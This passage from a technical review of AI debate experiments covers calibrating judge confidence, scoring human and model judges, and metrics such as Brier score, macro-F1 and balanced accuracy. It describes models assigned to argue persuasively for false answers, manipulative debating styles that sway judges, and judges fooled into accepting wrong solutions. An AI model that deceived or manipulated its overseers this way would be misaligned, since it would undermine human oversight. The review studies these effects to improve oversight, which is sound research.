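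For the judge that states 90% and is right 75% of the time, the odds should be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, $T = 2$ fits exactly. The same adjustment turns 99% into 91%, 95% into 81%, 80% into 67% and 60% into 55%, and leaves 50% unchanged. When the verdicts have several confidence levels, the experimenter chooses the $T$ that gives the best log score. A stated 100% has infinite odds, so the experimenter has to cap it below 100% first.

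Platt scaling is slightly more flexible because it replaces $1/T$ with a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$ to the right-hand side. If $p$ is the probability of answer A, the constant can correct for a judge's bias toward the first position. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and can fit any map that never decreases, but it needs more data to work well.

Temperature scaling never changes how the verdicts rank by confidence. If the judge writes 90% every time, the corrected number is also the same every time, say 75%, and the experimenter still can't tell which verdicts to check. Telling them apart requires more information than the stated number. Qi and colleagues add features of the judge's written analysis, such as the share of its steps that agree with the final verdict and the share of its quotations that occur in the source. On one workplace check, GPT-5.4-mini was right 84% of the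 time. Sending the 23% of verdicts with the lowest scores to a person would have caught 88% of the errors and left the remaining verdicts 97% accurate.

### Whether a map works on new questions

Experimenters can fit a map only on questions whose answers they know, but they ultimately want to use debate on questions they can't answer, so the map has to work on a different kind of question. Afrin and Shihab tested whether maps carry over to new domains, using 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and summarization. Each judge stated the probability that a small model's answer was correct, without reasoning first. The researchers fitted maps on 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 answers from another. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 labelled answers from the new domain.

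The table covers the main experiment, which used eight small judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 448 combinations of judge, old domain and new domain. The average Brier score without any map was 0.414.

| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
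| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Maps with more parameters transferred badly, while the one-parameter map did almost as well when fitted on other domains as when fitted on the new one. But the original scores were so bad that there was a lot of room for improvement, and even the best method only brought the average to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 baseline. Much of the benefit probably came from pulling wildly overconfident numbers towards the middle.

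A Platt map fitted on another domain may do more harm to a better judge. Four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a score of 0.299 (lower is better), and a map from another domain made the score worse in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Maps from other domains raised its score by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount and made no case worse. The Claude result comes from one judge with 40 answers per domain, so it is only suggestive.

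Afrin and Shihab found that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts whether a map will transfer. The correlation between the accuracy difference and the harm from a Platt map was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

They also prove that unlabelled examples alone can't guarantee calibration. Suppose the judge gives identical replies in two domains, but its answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any map from replies to confidence must give both domains the same number, which will be at least 25 points off in one of them. Recalibrating confidence on questions without an answer key therefore means assuming that the judge errs on them much as it did on the labelled debates. Even a few expert-checked answers from the new domain are valuable, and the table suggests using them for temperature scaling.

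### Acting on the number

Once the number is calibrated, someone still has to decide which verdicts to accept. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether models can make that decision themselves. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored zero. Answering with a probability $c$ of being right pays off on average when

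$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a 10-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a 100-point penalty, only if it is at least 99% confident. The prompt stated the penalty, but the models almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence was far below the threshold. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made practically no difference.

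Applying the threshold in a program worked better. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was still too high for the threshold to filter out enough errors.

These models were answering questions, but in a debate experiment too, the judge should report a probability and the experimenter's code should compare it with the cut-off. The correction has to come before that comparison. If a wrong verdict loses nine points and a right one gains one, the cut-off is 90%, and every verdict from the uncorrected judge in the first example passes. At 75% accuracy, each accepted verdict then loses $9 \times 0.25 - 0.75 = 1.5$ points on average.

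A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt maps and accepted every answer rated at 50% or more, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The map and the cut-off should be tested together on labelled debates that weren't used to fit them.

### When the judge has read a debate

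Most of this evidence comes from judges that compared two responses or checked a claim without any debaters. Debaters might make the judge's confidence more accurate by exposing errors, or they might make the judge more confident in its verdict, right or wrong.

The few results on debates are indirect. Carro and colleagues report that verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, which supports using confidence to rank verdicts but doesn't establish calibration. GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities were overconfident on the debates of Khan and colleagues. Persuasion can also mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where most debates were manipulated, the most confident human judges were right less than half the time. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who had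 little reason to abstain were more often confidently wrong after reading arguments.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the debating models' average confidence in winning rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds, and in 62% of debates both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance. Even when models were told they faced a copy of themselves and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average confidence rose from 50% to 57%. Judges may behave differently because they have no side to defend, but the result is a good reason not to use the debaters' confidence in place of the judge's.

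*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which one model gives a factual answer, another argues persuasively for a false one, and a judge picks between them and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. This measures how confident the judge is when it picks the false answer, but using the ratings as probabilities requires a fitted mapping.

An experimenter can run a similar test with percentages by asking the same judge the same questions twice, once without arguments and once after a debate. Suppose the judge gets 60 of 100 questions right without arguments, stating 65% confidence each time, and 80 right after the debate, stating 95% each time. Accuracy improves by 20 points, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.18. But the calibration gap grows from 5 to 15 points, and the judge states 95% confidence in all 20 of its remaining errors.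 A temperature map fitted on the first set of verdicts would lower the 95% only to 87%, which is still 7 points above the judge's accuracy. The experimenter therefore has to fit the map on debate verdicts, and fit a separate one for consultancy if the experiment includes it.

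## Collecting confidence from human judges

People have no token probabilities, so experimenters have to ask them how sure they are. Their answers depend on the wording of the question, as models' answers do, but also on practice and pay. Five experiments show how much this can vary. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and in Khan and colleagues' experiment answered questions about science-fiction stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19, Carro and colleagues used little-known technologies, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used detective mysteries.

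| Task | Judges | Sessions per judge | Confidence scale | When judges gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (2023) | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters | About 22 | Probability for each answer | Before the debate and on every turn |
| Stories (2024) | 21 hired annotators | About 45 | 5% to 95%, without 50% | After the debate |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views | About 13 | Rating from 0 to 100 | Before and after |
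| Technologies (2026) | 507 non-experts | 1 | Rating from 0 to 100 | Before and after |
| Mysteries (2026) | 369 online participants | 1 | Seven-point rating | After the debate |

### Scoring judges on their probabilities

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people argued both sides of a question about a story that the judge had not read. The judge gave a probability before the debate and again on each turn, and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

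$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Apart from the turn penalty, this is the log score with the sign reversed and the logarithm in base 2, so higher is better. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who says 90% loses 0.15 if right and 3.32 if wrong. The turn penalty is small, since a calibrated judge at 90% gains from another round if it adds just two points of confidence.

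Before judges submitted their judgments, the screen showed the score they would get if each answer turned out to be correct. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, but ranked them on a leaderboard.

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a clear difference. The expected calibration error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.16 or 0.17 for the other three conditions.

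Judges' log scores were worse than their accuracies would suggest. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, of which the turn penalty explains at most about 0.20, leaving −1.04 at best. That is no better than saying 50% every time, which would score −1, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. If they had said 74% in every session, they would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. Confident mistakes must account for the difference. In human debates, judges scored roughly −0.8 before the penalty, compared with −0.63 for saying 84%, their accuracy, every time.

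The calibration curves are consistent with this. Above 90% confidence, judges were overconfident in all four conditions. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. When judges ended a human debate at 95% confidence or more, they were right 88% of the time.

The answer key may explain part of that last gap. Debaters who had read the stories rated about 10% of the official answers as arguable and another 3% as wrong or probably wrong. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%, so a judge who reports 99% confidence on such questions will look overconfident even after reading carefully.

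Asking for a probability on every turn also shows how the judge reached the verdict. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that convinced them. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

### Training judges and giving feedback

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on 24 easy questions, showing them the right answer after each one. In a second week, the recruits judged 24 hard questions without learning the answers. The researchers then kept 21 of the judges, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. The researchers ignored accuracy on the hard questions because debate is meant for cases where nobody knows the answer. When they later ranked the judges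 by accuracy, they got nearly the same ranking.

During training, judges also saw a quadratic score, which rests on the same squared error as the Brier score. It confused them, and many decided that the best strategy was always to state the highest confidence allowed. It's easy to see how they might have learned this from the feedback. Suppose a judge believes an answer is 80% likely to be right:

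| Judge states | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |

The honest report scores better on average, but the exaggerated one scores better four times out of five, so a judge who sees only a few dozen scores can easily conclude that exaggerating is better. The 2023 interface showed judges both possible scores before they committed, which at least let them see how badly a confident mistake would score.

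The experimenters removed the score and told judges to aim for calibrated confidence. They also paid the judges to spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. After that, judges got no feedback on their verdicts.

These judges were underconfident in debates and better calibrated there than in consultancies, while GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities were overconfident on the same transcripts. The calibration game may have helped the judges, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. Feedback alone is evidently not enough, since the 2023 judges learned the right answer after every debate and competed on a proper scoring rule, yet were still overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%.

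Judges who get continuous feedback also keep changing during the experiment. In the 2023 study, consultancies began about four months after debates, when many of the judges had more practice. This should have favoured consultancy, so it doesn't explain why debate did better. Measurements are more stable if judges get feedback only during training, on separate questions.

Two smaller precautions from Khan and colleagues are worth copying. They drew each consultant's side at random instead of giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had believed the first few consultants would have a reason to distrust the rest, and their confidence would partly reflect how many honest consultants they thought were left. They also required a written explanation with every verdict. In 4% of the wrong debate verdicts, the explanation supported the other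 answer, so the judge had apparently entered the numbers the wrong way round. These cases made up only about one in 200 debate verdicts, but any scoring rule penalizes a confident slip heavily.

### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

The best evidence that human confidence can separate safe verdicts from doubtful ones is the result described earlier. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the static debates, in which the judge only read the transcript, and those verdicts were 94% accurate. Debate was also more accurate than consultancy at every other threshold.

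The 94% figure is imprecise. The test phase had 953 verdicts spread about evenly over four protocols, so about 155 static-debate verdicts passed the threshold. If those were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 89% to 97%. But the verdicts covered only 47 questions, with several judges on each, so the uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other experiments either. In the 2023 human debates, a much stricter threshold of 95% raised accuracy only from 84% to 88%. Those judges faced human debaters, who were better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers. The judges could also state any probability, and they had not played the calibration game. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

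In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, accuracy did not rise with confidence. Participants earned $4.50 plus $0.50 for naming the right culprit, so their pay did not depend on how accurately they rated their confidence. They were also new to the task, with one practice round before the only debate that counted. But inexperience can't fully explain the result, because the judges in Carro and colleagues' study also saw one debate each, and their most confident verdicts were more reliable than the rest.

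The debates themselves are a likelier cause. About four in five participants were assigned a debate in which one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Rhetoric that persuades a judge may well raise their confidence too, so experimenters should recheck the threshold whenever the debaters change.

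### What a cap does to the Brier score

The 95% cap that Khan and colleagues set limits the log loss, and it also changes the Brier score. Take a group of verdicts on which a judge would have said 100%. Of the two parts of the Brier score introduced earlier, the cap changes only the squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

| Share right | Brier score at 100% | Brier score at 95% |
|---|---|---|
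| 100% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 97.5% | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 94% | 0.0600 | 0.0565 |
| 88% | 0.1200 | 0.1105 |
| 75% | 0.2500 | 0.2275 |

The cap worsens a perfect judge's score by 0.0025, but it helps any judge whose "certain" verdicts are right less than 97.5% of the time. Forbidding 50% worsens the score of a judge with no idea by the same amount, since that judge has to say 45% or 55% and scores 0.2525 on average instead of 0.25.

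The improvement in the lower rows comes from the scale, since the judge knows no more than before. This matters when an experimenter compares people on a capped scale with a model that can report 100%. The comparison is fair if the experimenter limits the model's numbers to the same range before scoring them.

A cap can also make judges look underconfident. If the highest confidence a judge can report is 95%, a judge who reports 95% and is always right will look underconfident by five points. The cap can't explain all the underconfidence Khan and colleagues found, because verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, which the cap doesn't affect, were also right more often than the judges expected.

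The main drawback of a capped scale is that it can't distinguish 95% confidence from 99.9%. If the experiment is about decisions that need 99% certainty, judges need a finer scale at the top, and the experimenter needs enough verdicts in that range to test it.

### Asking before and after the debate

On the science-fiction questions, a judge's initial probability mostly confirms that they know nothing about the answer. In the 2023 study, the initial probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. It is much more useful on topics where people already have opinions.

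*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Both groups judged factual claims as true or false and rated their confidence, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o as debater or consultant.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
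|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After the sessions, debate was 10.1 points ahead of consultancy overall. It was already 1.8 points ahead in the judges' initial answers, which they gave before reading any arguments, so judges gained 8.3 points more in debate than in consultancy.

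Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The study's reported improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics are misleading because they are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. These gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

The initial answers also help show how consultants influenced judges. Judges who started with the right answer ended up right only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. With an honest consultant, 75% of those who started with the wrong answer ended up right.

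Confidence ratings add detail to these counts. In the study, each rating is positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong, so a judge who goes from 60 on the wrong answer to 70 on the right one gains 130 points. Debate raised scores by about 15 points on average for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' scores by 12.6 points and raised sceptics' scores by 6.9, though the change for sceptics could be due to chance.

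Asking twice can't fix one weakness in the comparison, which is that the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the experimenters then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges' initial accuracy was only slightly higher, but careful readers might still learn more from a debate.

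Carro and colleagues used judges' prior beliefs to make the test harder. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the technology, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, so initial accuracy was 41.3%, below chance. Judges who began with low confidence gained more from the debate. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In groups of judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a gain of 19.5 points compared with 16 for single judges.

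Asking judges for an answer before the debate could also make them reluctant to change their minds. Comparing them with a small group who answer only after the debate would show whether it does.

### Ratings that are not probabilities

Ratings from 0 to 100 need converting before scoring, as the COVID-19 data show. Some judges chose an answer but rated their confidence in it between 0 and 40. The published rates of changed answers imply that these judges were initially right about 57% of the time in the debate condition, apparently in 17 of 30 sessions. Those who rated their confidence at 70 or more were right about 70% of the time. The ratings carry some information, but a low rating means "I'm guessing", not "I'm probably wrong".

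This affects the Brier scores quoted earlier for this study, which appear to treat the ratings directly as probabilities. On that reading, a judge who rates a correct verdict at 20 gets a penalty of 0.64. If 0 means a guess and 100 means certainty, a rating of 20 is better read as a 60% chance of being right, and the penalty is 0.16. Because both protocols used the same scale, the finding that debate improved the score and consultancy worsened it is more reliable than any comparison with the 0.25 baseline.

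Halving the rating and adding 50 is a reasonable way to fix old data. A new experiment can avoid the problem by having human judges use the same 50-to-100 scale that suits model judges.

### When the wrong side argues badly

Researchers at New York University learned from two pilots that confidence data are only as good as the arguments judges have to resist. The five judges could not program, but had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. They had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with the help of a search engine and either two AI debaters or one consultant. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions, and the researchers recorded the probability that judges assigned to the correct answer.

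The models argued unconvincingly for false answers. One consultant, defending the claim that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world", argued that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical way. Another asserted that 14 is less than 5. One debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. The second pilot used harder code and Claude 3 Opus, which refused when the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. On the harder questions, even the models arguing for the right answer made too many mistakes.

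Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers considered the test invalid, rather than evidence against debate, and dropped the project in that form. High confidence in such a set-up mostly reflects how obvious the lies were, so it is a poor guide to what judges would report against a capable deceiver. It is worth running a few dishonest consultancies before collecting any calibration data. If they fool hardly any judges, the experiment needs better debaters or harder questions first.

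Averaging the recorded confidence in the correct answer hides differences between judges. An average of 80% could come from a judge who is always right and always says 80%, with a Brier score of 0.04, or from one who always says 100% and is wrong a fifth of the time, with a score of 0.20. The experimenter should therefore keep the confidence for every verdict.

### Model judges with human-like personas

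Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model that could stand in for them would be convenient. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tried this by giving GPT-4o each human participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and having it judge as that person.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
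| Qwen2.5-7B without persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 69.8% |

The persona judges were clearly more accurate, but in debates they did not match human verdicts more often. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of the claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

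It is also unclear whether the personas caused the gain in accuracy. In the published consultancy prompts, the persona version includes a rule for when to treat evidence as verified that the default version lacks. If the debate prompts differ in the same way, the rule could have caused some of the gain.

The model judges answered only "true" or "false", so the experiment can't show whether their confidence would have resembled that of the people they were imitating. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask the models to rate their confidence before and after the debate, as the human judges did.

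## How the verdict format changes debate results

Suppose an experimenter runs four debates and four consultancies. The judge gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45 in the debates, and 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 in the consultancies. Which protocol did better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Debate | Consultancy | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice accuracy | 75% | 75% | Neither |
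| Mean probability on the correct answer | 0.63 | 0.71 | Consultancy |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.23 | Debate |
| Accuracy if 0.40 to 0.60 counts as undecided | 100% at 25% coverage | 75% at 100% coverage | Depends on the cost of errors |
| The same, with undecided verdicts counted as half right | 63% | 75% | Consultancy |

Debate gets the better Brier score because of one confident mistake, the 0.05, which accounts for 98% of consultancy's total penalty. Mean probability penalises that mistake much less, and it also rewards exaggeration. A judge who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right scores 0.52 on average by reporting 60% and 0.60 by claiming certainty. A study that reports only mean probability can therefore make a protocol look better just because it makes the judge more confident.

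Published debate studies differ in how they score verdicts, and also in what they ask the judge to do.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Kenton and colleagues compared a prompt that asked the judge only for its answer with one that asked it to reason in writing first. Written reasoning either made no significant difference to accuracy or lowered it. They suggest that when a weak judge works through the question itself, it pays less attention to the stronger debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

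Their review of 12 failed debates on logic problems fits this. In each, their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. But these judges are from 2024 or earlier, before models that reason at length became common, so the result may not hold for current judges.

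The closest test with newer models changed how the judge was told to reason, not whether it reasoned. Elasky and colleagues had a judge accept or reject programming solutions by Qwen3.5-122B. Their original prompt told the judge to trace the code through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They then noticed that the judge sometimes invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to overrule two debaters who both said, correctly or not, that the solution worked. They removed all four instructions and ran the judge again on the same transcripts. The table gives macro-F1, their average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect":

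| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt halved debate's lead over consultancy, almost entirely because consultancy improved. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead could be due to chance. The debaters' speeches are identical in all four rows, so the apparent benefit of debate ranges from large to doubtful depending on the judge and the prompt.

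In consultancy, the smaller judge overruled correct solutions because of its own faulty checks, which resembles what Kenton and colleagues describe. The debate results don't fit that description, since removing the instructions changed those scores by at most 1.4 points.

The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on another judge, gpt-oss-20B. Its debate score fell from 0.787 to 0.732, but the share of its debate verdicts that the parser could read also fell from over 99% to 87%. The longer instructions had apparently helped this judge format its reply, so some of the drop may come from unreadable verdicts rather than worse judgment. When testing reasoning instructions, a change in accuracy is hard to interpret without first checking the invalid replies.

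The choice of final question also affects the result. Carro and colleagues found the 16-point gain in human accuracy when they asked about the claim that the models had debated (p = 0.028). When they asked about a different claim about the same technology, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over to related topics, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is not evidence of carryover.

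### Accepting one answer or choosing between two

When a judge chooses between two answers, placing the correct one in each position equally often keeps the judge from gaining by always picking A. Accept-or-reject verdicts have no such safeguard, so a judge that always says "correct" appears more accurate as the proposer gets stronger.

Letting the models choose their own side creates a similar problem. When Kenton and colleagues assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, consultancy was more accurate on tasks with a hidden text, and the two were about equally accurate on the others. The judge agreed with the consultant more often than with that debater, which helps accuracy as long as the model has chosen correctly. When the model had chosen wrongly, the judge was much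 more accurate in debate.

Consultancy can have the better average even though debate is better at catching errors. When the consultant is right 90% of the time, the average is a poor measure of performance on the other 10%, which are the cases that oversight is for.

### Measures for accept-or-reject verdicts

The simplest way to separate judgment from a bias towards "correct" is to compare the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $t$, with the share of wrong ones that it accepts, $f$. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the difference between the two:

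$$J = t - f$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts answers at random, regardless of how often it accepts. Balanced accuracy, here the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, equals $(J+1)/2$, so it gives the same information on a more familiar scale.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* why J is useful for comparing models. A judge that accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of incorrect ones will accept a share $tx + f(1-x)$ of the answers from a model with accuracy $x$. If two models' accuracies differ by $\Delta x$, their acceptance rates differ by $(t-f)\,\Delta x$, which is J times the true difference. For example, a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ has a J of 0.5. It accepts 70% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and 75% from one that is right 70% of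 the time, so a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 5-point difference in acceptance rate.

Macro-F1 depends on the share of correct answers among those being judged as well as on the judge, and it can rank judges differently from balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 model responses, 83 of which break a rule. A vigilant judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses. A lenient judge catches 57% and clears 92%. The lenient judge scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68) and plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but lower on balanced accuracy (0.75 to 0.81).

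J is limited because it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model and gives equal weight to both kinds of error. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly accepting an answer worse than wrongly rejecting one, and anyone who agrees should look at $f$ separately.

### Objections to the proposer-critic study

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1 in the study's online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. Macro-F1 favours judges that use both labels about equally, and consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Debate could therefore score higher than consultancy even if it doesn't make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

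For example, suppose half of the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. One accepts half of the answers and the other accepts 90%. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40, although both judges are useless. (The reader's comment puts the lower score at 0.18, which is too low for macro-F1 when half the answers are correct.)

Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for their larger Qwen pairing on programming problems. The judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges accepting at random at those rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 1 point, while the real difference was 14. They also published debate's lead in accuracy and balanced accuracy. The table sets these beside the macro-F1 leads, all in percentage points:

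| Task | Judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 1.1* | 1.3* |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −0.7* | 0.6* |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
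| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 2.3* | 1.5* |

\* Could be due to chance.

The reply holds up well for logic and programming, where debate's lead in balanced accuracy is about as large as its lead in macro-F1. J is balanced accuracy on another scale, so it leads to the same conclusion. The objection has more force for mathematics. Debate's lead for Qwen3.5-35B is 15.5 points in macro-F1, but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. Debate is still ahead, but macro-F1 makes its benefit look much larger than the other two measures do.

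The choice of baseline matters about as much. Elasky and colleagues also showed judges the proposed solution with no arguments. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 this way, against 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. Debate beat consultancy here only because the consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score. For Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, debate scored 15.5 points higher than consultancy but only 4.9 points higher than the solution alone.

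The same reader questioned whether this is debate at all, since the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and compared the set-up to a grader with extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't adversarial, so their results are better evidence about independent criticism than about a contest between two sides. Where debate helped, removing every speech after the critic's first left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

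Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failure that Elasky and colleagues describe, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code, and rejected the criticism with high confidence. Written checks like this look convincing in a transcript, so it is worth comparing a few of them with the code.

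### When both answers can be wrong

Elasky and Nakasako reported a mostly negative result for debate in February 2026, three months before the proposer-critic study. In half of their conditions, two models each wrote a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In the other half, the judge assessed one solution after an exchange between its proposer and a critic. Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one.

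The worst case was on programming problems, where GPT-5-mini wrote two solutions and GPT-5-nano judged them. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were 62% accurate after consultancy and 11% after debate.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That assumption is true, and therefore harmless, when the judge must choose between a right and a wrong answer. A judge could therefore do well in most debate experiments and still fail badly when both answers may be wrong. An experimenter who plans to use debate in such cases needs to include them in the test.

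The later study offers a different explanation, that the answer key was faulty. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench, which checks code with automatic tests. An audit by Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten. The judge accepted both solutions but the test failed them, so the scoring counted two reasonable verdicts as errors.

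Faulty tests probably explain part of the result but not all of it. Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired many of the tasks before running their experiment. They also found significant losses for debate in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers. Only four of the eight used programming problems, so at least two of the losses were on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with exact solutions. Rescoring the February verdicts with the corrected tests would show how much of the programming result remains.

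Weak judges are another likely cause. Qwen3-4B served as a judge in both studies and got no clear benefit from debate in either. The judges that benefited in the later study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are much more capable.

### Agent score difference

A judge can be accurate under a protocol that gives nobody a reason to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol in which a strong model picks an answer to argue for and the judge always accepts it, even when it is wrong. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate.

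Their agent score difference (ASD), the difference between log probabilities described earlier, exposes this problem:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \ln p_\top - \ln p_\bot$$

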